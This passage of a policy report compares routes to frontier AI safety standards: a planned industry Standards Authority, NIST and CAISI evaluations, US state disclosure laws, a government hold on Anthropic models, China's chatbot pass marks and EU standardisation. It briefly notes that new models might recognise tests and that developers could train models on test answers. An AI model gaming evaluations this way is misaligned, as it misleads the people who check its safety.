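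Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted federal oversight of their AI safety group, but that plan stalled. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the companies were going ahead without federal oversight. They hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

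The Authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to reports summarised in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, adds that the Authority would turn the companies' earlier pledges into specific practices. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself, as CAISI, the US government's AI testing office, now does. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser and venture capitalist, about becoming chief executive.

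Two companies can currently make the same promise to test their models, do very different things, and both claim to have kept it. Turning pledges into specific practices would address this weakness.

Stan notes that nobody has set out the Authority's enforcement powers. Without a law behind it, the Authority could publish a member's failures, withhold a certificate or expel the member. Members could also agree by contract to pay fines, but a company might resign to avoid a large fine unless the contract prevented it. Those contracts would not bind companies that never joined. The Authority does not appear to have launched by early December 2026.

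The table shows how far each effort reaches.

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Frontier Model Forum | Accord 2026 | Planning the Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes, joined later | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
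| Cohere | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mistral, Z.ai | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | No |

The Seoul pledge had the most signatories, including one Chinese company, but it left each company to write its own limits. The Authority would write common limits, but only three companies are planning it so far.

### The case for letting companies lead

Developers know things that outsiders don't, because they have the unreleased models, the records of failed tests and near misses, and the staff who understand both. A committee without them might write a test that the newest models can already recognise. This is a strong reason for companies' engineers to help write standards, but a weaker reason to let companies control the final text, because they can share models and records with outside experts and leave the decision to somebody else.

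Companies can also act quickly. The accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week, but it only listed layers and set no limits. Writing minimum standards is harder and will have taken four months if the companies meet the January deadline, which would still be fast for a standard.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic argue that industry practices can keep up with cyber risks and prevent a "race to the bottom", as Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. Their argument depends on companies developing these practices alongside government oversight, which the three companies' current plan for the Authority does not include.

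### The case against

The companies that would write the limits would also lose money by obeying them. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs the public $100 billion and the developer $10 billion, and that three months of extra testing would remove the danger but cost the developer $300 million in sales. The developer's expected loss from the accident is only $100 million, so it saves money by skipping the tests, even though the public would want them because its own expected loss is $1 billion.

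Defenders of self-regulation can reply that an accident at one company hurts all of them, through lost customers and harsher laws. If the accident would also cost four rivals $10 billion each, the five companies together face an expected loss of $500 million, and it pays them to insist on the tests. This is a good argument for a joint body over separate company policies, but it fails if the danger falls mostly on people the companies will never have to compensate, or if the joint body can't make the careless member comply.

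Companies can also leave a voluntary scheme when it becomes expensive, as they have with their pledges to pause. If they leave openly, customers and lawmakers at least have warning and can respond. Pledges can also become the basis for laws, and California now requires large developers to publish the kind of framework that companies first promised in Seoul. But companies tend to leave when competition is fiercest, which is also when the public most needs them to keep their promises.

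In September, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to The Straits Times, he agreed that AI needs guardrails but asked "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. If hospitals began to require the Authority's certificate, Cohere might have to pass tests that three competitors had designed around their own systems.

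The planners could answer that a small group can agree sooner, and that the most capable models need standards most urgently. Those reasons would justify having a small group write a first draft, but not denying later members a vote or charging them more than the founders for the same certificate.

### Antitrust law

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition, so a shared method for testing models would probably be lawful. An agreement to delay releases is much riskier because it resembles an agreement to limit output, which courts often rule illegal without considering its benefits.

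Companies can break antitrust law even when they mean well. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price because, they argued, cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court held that they could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they agreed to slow down together because racing is dangerous.

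Companies can also break the law by misusing a fair procedure. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit feared that a private fire-safety association would approve plastic conduit. They recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to approve it lost 394 to 390. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not protected lobbying of government, although many governments adopted the association's code as law.

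A common standard can hold safety back. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies would run the same risk if they agreed not to test more than the standard required. A minimum standard that lets every company do more is much safer.

Industry bodies can reduce their antitrust risk by admitting any qualified company, publishing the reasons for each rule and letting every member decide separately when to release its models. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. A 2004 law spares qualifying standards bodies the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs can usually claim. But the law doesn't protect the companies that take part, and a body qualifies only if its procedures are open, balance different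 interests and allow appeals. An authority controlled by three companies would struggle to meet those conditions.

These precautions may be enough for common tests and incident reports. They would do little to protect companies in a joint slowdown, which Amodei called for in September with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Hassabis. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down would be taking a serious legal risk unless Congress permitted the slowdown or the government imposed it.

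## What do governments do when they set AI standards themselves?

A government can bind companies that would never join an industry body. So far governments have used four instruments for AI: voluntary guidance, laws that make developers publish their safety practices, control over the release of particular models, and technical standards with numerical limits. The United States has tried the first three, and China has gone furthest with technical standards.

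### Guidance that anyone may ignore

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Congress ordered the framework in a 2020 law but gave NIST no power to enforce it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes an open drafting process, with a public request for information, three workshops, and comments on a concept paper and two drafts.

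The framework divides the work into four functions. A hospital that wanted to use the dosing chatbot might apply them like this:

- **Govern:** The hospital decides who answers for its AI, trains them, keeps a list of its AI systems and plans for a supplier's failure.
- **Map:** It writes down what the chatbot is for, who will use it and what a wrong dose could do, then makes a first decision on whether to go ahead.
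- **Measure:** It tests the chatbot before use and regularly afterwards, and records how uncertain the results are.
- **Manage:** It decides which risks to deal with first and acts on them, if necessary by switching the chatbot off.

Like ISO/IEC 42001, the framework does not set a level of acceptable risk. Organisations choose their own unless a law or sector rule sets one. NIST also acknowledged that experts had not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risks, which would have made limits hard to set.

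There is little evidence that organisations use the framework. TechTarget's *Enterprise businesses use NIST AI RMF to guide AI use* reports that companies treat it as a guide. It cites Ashley Casovan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, who calls such guides a good starting point but not a formal standard. NIST has published statements of support from a software trade association and a Georgetown University research centre, but these don't show that either organisation follows the framework. NIST left the question of whether the framework makes AI systems safer to later evaluations, for which it still had to develop measures.

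Voluntary guidance can still have legal effects. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review can defend itself by showing that it substantially followed NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI.

Politicians can also change guidance easily. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. One of the six categories under "Govern" concerns workforce diversity and inclusion, and recommends that people with varied backgrounds and expertise inform decisions about risk. NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 in December, almost four years after the original. The draft keeps the four functions but replaces "AI" in the title with "SI", for "Super Intelligence".

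### CAISI's current work

NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements. CSIS lists such agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Much of CAISI's standards work is meant to help industry write standards, so it hardly counts as a government-led route. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), for example, commits the centre to holding technical meetings, finding gaps and producing voluntary guidelines "to inform industry-led standardization".

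NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which CAISI released in draft on 24 November, could matter more. Comments are open until 22 February. *Uplift* is the difference a model makes to what somebody can do, such as how much further a novice gets in planning a biological attack with the model than with a search engine. A common method for measuring uplift would let outsiders compare companies' results, even if each company kept its own limit.

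Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that NIST will grade models in selected areas using data it does not share, which should make it harder for developers to train their models on the answers. In May, NIST brought together more than 400 people from government, industry and universities to discuss AI incidents. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the agency may now update its guidelines on responding to cyber incidents and write new material for model developers.

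### Three states require disclosure

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, assess their models for catastrophic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The California and New York laws apply in full to a developer that has used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and has annual revenue of at least $500 million.

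| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Compulsory from 2028 |

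None of these laws sets a test that a model must pass. One developer could promise to hold back any model that doubles a novice's success at planning a biological attack, and another could promise to act only if a model multiplies it by ten. Both would comply if they published their promises and kept them. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticizes the state laws mainly because they do not guarantee that a framework is adequate.

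California's law requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, but it names no particular document. If an accepted test of biological uplift appeared next year, developers would have to explain how they used it or that they had decided not to, and California would not need to amend its law.

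The laws mostly turn existing company practice into legal requirements. CSIS found that their core duties, such as publishing a framework and assessing and reducing risks, also appear in the Seoul commitments and in Anthropic's proposal for legislation. Legislators dropped most of the proposals that went further. The California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and no later state bill in the CSIS comparison included that requirement. Drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluations, but their sponsors removed the requirement before the final versions.

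The laws still have some force. A company that breaks its own published framework now risks a fine, and the duty to report incidents goes beyond anything in the Seoul commitments or Anthropic's proposal. California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers. A company policy cannot do this convincingly because the employer could change it.

Even with numerical thresholds, it is hard to tell which developers the laws cover. Using public estimates, CSIS counted only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations in May 2026, all made by xAI or OpenAI. But Anthropic has also published a compliance framework for the California law, which suggests that public estimates miss some of the largest training runs. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less of it.

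### Stopping a model without a published standard

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a model called Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House, which had opposed most AI regulation, began to consider reviewing such models before release. An executive order in early June called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly ruled out any licensing requirement. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that an earlier draft had a much longer review period.

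On 12 June the government issued an export-control directive that barred everyone except US citizens from using Mythos or another Anthropic model, Fable. Export controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. An online service cannot quickly check every user's citizenship, so such a ban can force it to block all users. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July.

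The episode shows how much power a government has. The government took two leading models off the market for 19 days, which no industry body could have done to an unwilling member. But it did not base the decision on a published test, so Anthropic could not have checked beforehand whether it would pass, its rivals could not tell whether the same rule applied to them, and customers could not know what had made the models acceptable by July.

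Officials then negotiated with the companies over voluntary standards for new models. Stan reports that these were to include benchmarks and timelines, and to settle who could use the models in the United States and abroad. The White House finalised the framework in August but has not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). ARI describes the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, reaches a similar view and notes that OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

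Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of questions about pathogens might help an attacker, and developers could train their models to pass the test. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish which dangers it tests for, what result would delay a release, how long a review may last and how a company can appeal. A framework that only its signatories have seen cannot serve as a common standard, because nobody else can apply or check it.

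### China's numerical tests

China began with a regulation, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. It requires companies to undergo a security assessment and register before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Six months later the standards committee TC260 published TC260-003, a technical document specifying what the assessment should contain. In April 2025 the government issued a national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November.

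TC260 is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. It includes officials, state research institutes, universities and companies, and it publishes drafts for comment. The Cyberspace Administration of China guides the committee's work and also registers chatbots, so the same agency influences the standards and enforces them.

The 2024 document has the kind of pass marks that American guidance lacks:

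| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The chatbot's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

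The pass mark for answers is lenient. A chatbot that gave unacceptable answers to 8% of such questions would pass about 99% of the time. The company may also do the assessment itself.

The standard's definition of safety is political as well as technical. It lists 31 types of risk, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. Others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers in services such as medical advice. It sets no pass mark for whether a model helps with biological weapons or escapes human control. TC260 discusses such dangers in a separate, non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework*.

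The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, even though all three face more detailed compulsory tests in China than any American company faces in the United States. Those tests mostly concern what a chatbot says to the public, whereas the institute was looking for plans to prevent catastrophes.

The "T" in GB/T 45654 marks it as a recommended standard, which companies are formally free to ignore. But a company that wants to register a chatbot has to submit an assessment, and TC260's document specifies that the chatbot be assessed against these requirements. By the end of March 2025, companies had registered 346 generative AI services.

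China's standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, is also formally compulsory. Since September 2025 it has required a visible or audible label and a hidden one in the file's data. On a picture, the visible label's text must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side, or 40 pixels for a picture measuring 1,000 by 800. A label on a video must stay on screen for at least two seconds. An audio clip can be labelled with a short rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. An inspector can check these labels by measuring, timing or listening to them. The hidden label is weaker because a screenshot doesn't preserve it.

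China therefore had a usable text within six months of its regulation, and companies had a strong reason to follow it. The work went quickly partly because officials already knew which content they wanted to keep off the internet, and because a person can judge a chatbot's answer by reading it, which is easier than judging whether a model would resist being shut down.

### Who would write the standard under the bills in Congress?

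Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, and none was law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the AI policy newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on who would decide what counts as safe enough:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Developers would presumably go on writing their own limits, with a regulator able to step in.
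- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before an advanced model is released. The regulator would have to decide what earns approval, so it would be writing a standard whether or not it published one.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies. It would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, so officials would write at least that limit. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

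Companies and campaigners have made their own proposals. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined OpenAI's line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. OpenAI would make evaluation by CAISI compulsory, but CAISI would develop the methods with the companies whose models it evaluated and could not block a release. Anthropic proposes tests modelled on aviation regulation, after which the government could block or reverse a release.

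ARI would give the regulator alone the power to write minimum standards. Developers would have "real input", which ARI distinguishes from authorship. The regulator would review the minimum on a fixed cycle and could not reduce the public's margin of safety. In an emergency, officials could halt a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they went to court. This procedure would have made the June episode easier to challenge. The promise never to lower the margin of safety may be harder to keep, because the regulator would need a reliable way to measure that margin.

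### The case for letting governments lead

Elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how much danger other people should bear, because companies have a financial stake in the decision. If a legislature sets a bad limit, voters can remove it, which they can't do with a standards committee.

Governments can also punish violations, but the size of the penalty matters. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would hardly deter the developer in the earlier example, which stood to lose $300 million in sales by testing for longer. The power to stop a release would deter it, because the developer would lose the sales it hoped to gain by testing less.

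The strongest argument for government standards is probably that a law also covers the least careful developers, who are the least likely to join a voluntary body. However, a national law has limited reach abroad. The United States can stop a foreign company from selling a service to Americans, but it can't easily stop people from downloading a model whose weights are already public. A common standard would therefore need several governments to adopt it.

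Governments also know things that companies don't. OpenAI's proposal mentions classified intelligence and expertise in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Khan accepts this but points out that officials would still need security clearances and arrangements for sharing data before evaluators could use any of it.

### The case against

Most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. CAISI has an annual budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in since.

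Staff shortages can weaken a strict law. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline for testing it. Suppose five developers each released a major model every two months, and a team needed 30 days to test each one. Testing all 30 models a year would take three teams. A single team could test only about 12, and the other 18 would be released untested.

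With only about five frontier developers in the country, the government does not need a large agency, and Khan thinks that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new market of private assessors. Britain's larger budget shows that poor funding is a choice. But more money would not solve everything, because Khan notes that nobody has an agreed way to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself, and companies face the same problem.

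Political control is a more serious objection. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. ABC News reports that critics fear officials could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. In China, where the government has few checks on it, the safety standard is also a tool of censorship.

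Defenders of government standards can point out that the law generally requires US agencies to publish a draft of a binding rule, consider comments and give reasons, and lets companies or citizens challenge the result in court. Khan argues that this openness stops frequent revision from turning into capture. Voluntary guidance and private agreements have far less of this protection, so the informality that American companies often prefer makes political interference easier. For example, the White House could order changes to NIST's voluntary framework with a sentence in a plan, while a binding rule would have been harder to rewrite.

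Different governments may also write different rules. Deadlines for reporting incidents are a small problem, since a company that reports every incident within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger, meets the deadlines in all three states. Differing definitions are harder to reconcile. A patient's death after a chatbot recommended the wrong dose would probably not be a critical safety incident in California, but the code of practice under the EU's AI Act covers individual deaths. The United States and China differ even more. They could agree on the format of a label or a test for biological uplift, but are unlikely to agree on which political questions a chatbot should refuse.

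CSIS sees some benefit in the variety of state laws, because states can try out rules that Congress might later adopt. OpenAI wants Congress to copy the state laws into a national one and then override them. Khan warns that Congress could override the states in a day, but CAISI might need years to develop the tests that the national law would rely on. Agencies have already spent four years trying to settle which cyber incidents companies must report under a 2022 law. If Congress acted too early, California would lose a law that already works, and developers would answer to an unfinished federal standard.

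## How do open standards bodies work, and is any route faster?

International standards bodies can help countries avoid conflicting rules, because many countries vote on a single text. Companies, public authorities, researchers and civil society can all help write it. The usual complaint is that this takes too long. The European Union asked two such bodies for AI standards in May 2023, and by early December 2026 only one of those standards had legal effect.

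### From proposal to publication

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. Suppose British hospitals want an international test for chatbots that advise staff on drug doses. The project would normally go through six stages:

1. **Proposal:** BSI, the British member of ISO, proposes the project. The countries in SC 42 vote on whether to start, and at least five of them have to promise experts.
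2. **Working draft:** A group of experts writes the text. They speak for themselves at this stage, not for their countries, and argue about matters such as whether a refusal counts as a failure.
3. **Committee draft:** The countries in SC 42 send comments, and the experts answer them and revise the text. They may need several rounds.
4. **Public enquiry:** ISO and IEC send the draft to all their national members for 12 weeks. Many members publish it at home, so a pharmacist or a patients' group can comment too. The members then vote.
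5. **Final vote:** Members vote yes or no on the corrected text. ISO can skip this vote if the enquiry led to no technical changes.
6. **Publication:** ISO and IEC sell the standard, and each country decides whether to adopt it.

According to ISO (2026), a draft needs approval from at least 75% of the members that vote, both at the enquiry and in the final vote. If 40 countries voted on the dosing test, it could pass with up to 10 rejections.

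ISO expects the whole process to take about three years, but a committee can run many projects at once. SC 42 began work in 2017 and had published six standards by December 2020, and ISO now credits it with 59 that support the United Nations' development goals. The procedure became a little simpler on 5 October 2026, when a single rulebook replaced the overlapping ones that ISO, IEC and their joint committee had used (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

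### Who votes, and what consensus means

In SC 42, each country's national standards body casts one vote. In December 2020 ISO listed 31 participating countries, which are expected to vote, and 16 observers. The United States votes through ANSI, which also runs the committee's secretariat. The European Commission, Consumers International and MLCommons can read and comment on the committee's documents but can't vote. Companies can't vote either, but their employees can join national delegations.

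Two regional bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up Europe's committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. More than 1,000 experts contribute through five working groups, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). Another 17 organisations, including the European Trade Union Confederation, may comment, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. National bodies again vote, but larger countries count for more, so a standard needs support from most countries and from countries that together have most of the population. Only members from the EU and its close partners in the European Economic Area decide on standards that the Commission has requested. Once they approve one, every CEN and CENELEC member, unlike ISO's members, must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

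Both committees aim for consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important group of stakeholders. Suppose three countries insist that the dosing test should count every refusal as a failure. The committee has to consider their reasons and try to resolve the objection, perhaps by limiting how many refusals the test allows. If the three still object, the committee's leaders judge whether the opposition is serious enough to stop the draft. When they are unsure, a two-thirds majority can be enough for the draft to go ahead.

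Consensus gives a minority time to point out a real problem, but it can also weaken a standard. Thirty countries may find it easier to agree that each company should set its own pass mark than to agree on a single mark. That may be one reason ISO/IEC 42001 contains no required score.

### How a voluntary text gains legal force

The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no percentage. High-risk systems include many that companies use to select job applicants, score borrowers or sort emergency patients. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to turn the Act's general duties into technical requirements in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

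A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity with the parts of the law that the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. If an inspector doubts that the maker of the triage assistant has an adequate quality management system, the maker can show that it followed the standard, and the inspector then has to prove that the system still breaks the law. Without a standard, the maker would have to defend its own method.

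*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that a standard gains legal effect only when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. An annex to each standard links its clauses to articles of the law, and consultants appointed by the Commission check those links. The Commission then does its own review before citing the standard. Its officials also attend JTC 21's meetings but do not write the text.

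If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss a deadline or deliver something inadequate, the Commission can write *common specifications* itself. It must also have cited no suitable standard and expect none within a reasonable time. Like the standards, these specifications give a presumption of conformity, and a company that uses another method must justify it as at least equivalent. MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reports that officials told EU lawmakers they had no plans to write any. Writing them would probably have required many of the experts already busy with the standards.

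### One standard in 41 months

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline set in the Commission's request. They then missed a second deadline in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

The first standard published was EN 18286, which covers quality management. Its public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2026) records, and the national bodies finished voting on 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. The Official Journal has cited it, and Digital Policy Alert dates the legal effect to 14 October. The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development that month. The maker of the triage assistant can therefore rely on a harmonised standard for its quality management, but not for its accuracy tests.

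Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, so the EU had to change the law to postpone them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), Parliament approved the postponement on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The presidents of both institutions signed the law on 8 July, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

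The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The Commission had proposed that the duties begin once the standards were ready, and no later than these dates. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin even if some standards are missing.

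The delay can last beyond those dates. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company that puts a hiring program on the market before December 2027 can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, so an employer could still be buying that program in 2030. The requirements apply once the company significantly changes the design.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they only give the EU more time. But Raposo mainly objects that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, an objection that faster standards would not resolve.

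### Where the time went

Most of the delay came before the formal voting stages. Of the 41 months between the request and the citation of EN 18286, about 29 passed before the public enquiry opened. The enquiry, the vote, publication and the Commission's review took the other 12.

Drafting was slow partly because the law was unfinished. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but the EU did not publish the final AI Act until July 2024. For more than a year, the experts were writing standards for duties that could still change.

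They also could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because its goals and definitions differ from those of the AI Act. BSI (2026) compared the Act's article on quality management with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. Neither standard covers a strategy for complying with the Act, reports of serious incidents or communication with the authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets a company leave out controls, including some on data, if it can justify doing so, while the Act makes data management compulsory.

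AI is difficult to standardize because a standard needs a method that independent laboratories can repeat with similar results. Bisconti and Galisai note that an AI model can answer the same question differently each time and that small changes in the test data can sharply lower its score. They suggest that standards define how much variation is acceptable instead of requiring identical answers. They also expect sector standards to set limits on errors, so some numerical limits will have to wait for those standards.

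Finally, the European standards depend on one another. If the accuracy standard refers to a risk assessment, the people drafting it need to know what the risk management standard will require. A late change to one can create more work on several others.

European bodies have worked faster on simpler subjects. In 2024 the Commission requested standards for digital product passports (electronic records about a product). It cited six of them about two years later, in July 2026 (European Commission, 2026), although it had to change the deadlines there too. Those standards mostly specify identifiers, data formats and connections between systems, so writing them, as with the Model Context Protocol, doesn't require deciding how much risk a patient should bear.

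### The Code of Practice

The EU took a different route for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Act provides for a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers of these models can meet their duties. The Commission's AI Office organised the work, and independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the code. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part. They first met on 30 September 2024 and commented on three drafts.

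The experts finished the code on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months after that first meeting and about ten weeks after the legal deadline. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover general-purpose models broadly, while its third and last chapter, on safety and security, covers only the most capable. By early August about 25 companies had signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

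The code moved faster than the standards for several reasons. Its drafters could settle disagreements themselves, without waiting for national bodies to vote. They could build on existing company frameworks, and companies wanted an answer because the duties that the code explains were due to apply in August 2025. The safety chapter also avoids the hardest decision, how much risk is acceptable, by letting each company set its own level and requiring it to justify the choice.

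The AI Act reserves the presumption of conformity for companies that follow harmonised standards or common specifications, so signing the code does not provide it. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies, but the authorities do not have to accept the code as sufficient or prove that it is insufficient. The 2026 amendment also removes the Commission's power to approve a code in a formal legal act. Approval could have given the code general validity across the EU, but legislators considered it unnecessary because codes have "limited legal effect".

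This distinction is reasonable because national bodies vote on a harmonised standard and the Commission checks it against the law clause by clause, while a code depends on the judgement of a few experts and an official assessment. But model makers cannot yet choose the stronger protection of a harmonised standard, because as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

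### Is industry faster?

The table compares the routes. For each text, the clock starts when somebody ordered it, promised it or publicly began work on it.

| Text | Time to a text | Time to wide adoption | Time to binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (company) | Unknown, because Anthropic drafted it privately | OpenAI adopted it 4 months after publication | None |
| White House accord (industry) | About 1 week | 6 companies signed at once | None |
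| Safety frameworks promised in Seoul (industry) | Up to 9 months under the pledge | 12 companies after about 18 months | 20 months, in California |
| NIST framework (government) | About 2 years | Little evidence | None |
| California's SB 53 (government) | 9 months | Automatic for the companies it covers | 12 months |
| China's chatbot tests (government) | 6 months | 346 registered services after 20 months | 6 months, through registration |
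| EU Code of Practice (multi-stakeholder) | 9 months | About 25 companies after 10 months | None; authorities could enforce the duties it explains after 22 months |
| EN 18286 (multi-stakeholder) | 38 months | Too early to tell | None; the first duties it supports begin after 55 months |

Industry's accord was the fastest text to produce, but its minimum internal standards are a fairer comparison. They will have taken four months if the companies meet their January deadline. China took six months to produce pass marks, and the EU's code took nine months with nearly 1,000 participants. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI has not produced a standard in the five months since Demis Hassabis called for such a body. So companies can be much faster than a formal standards committee, but they are not clearly faster than a government that knows what it wants or an open process with a firm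 deadline.

Adoption depends more on incentives than on who wrote the standard. OpenAI adopted Anthropic's protocol quickly because it made OpenAI's products more useful. Companies signed the EU's code within weeks because a law was about to apply to them. By contrast, Mistral and Z.ai had not kept their Seoul pledge after two years.

Only governments have made any of these texts binding on companies that did not agree to them. Industry can still shorten the wait for binding rules. California's law, which repeats much of the Seoul pledge, took effect 20 months after the pledge. But the legislature had already spent most of 2024 on the bill that the governor vetoed, so the 12 months in the table understate how long it took.

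Companies also revise their documents faster. The developers of the Model Context Protocol issued four versions between November 2024 and November 2025, while NIST took almost four years to draft a second version of its framework, and ISO normally reviews its standards every five years. Fast revision is valuable when a new danger appears, but it also makes it easier to drop a promise, as xAI did with outside tests of its safeguards.

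Comparing the routes by speed favours industry in one respect, because companies choose which subjects to cover. They began with general promises and standards for connecting products, while the EU gave its standards bodies ten difficult subjects at once. No route has yet produced a common numerical limit on the dangerous capabilities of frontier models, so nobody knows which would do that fastest.

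### What a rushed text loses

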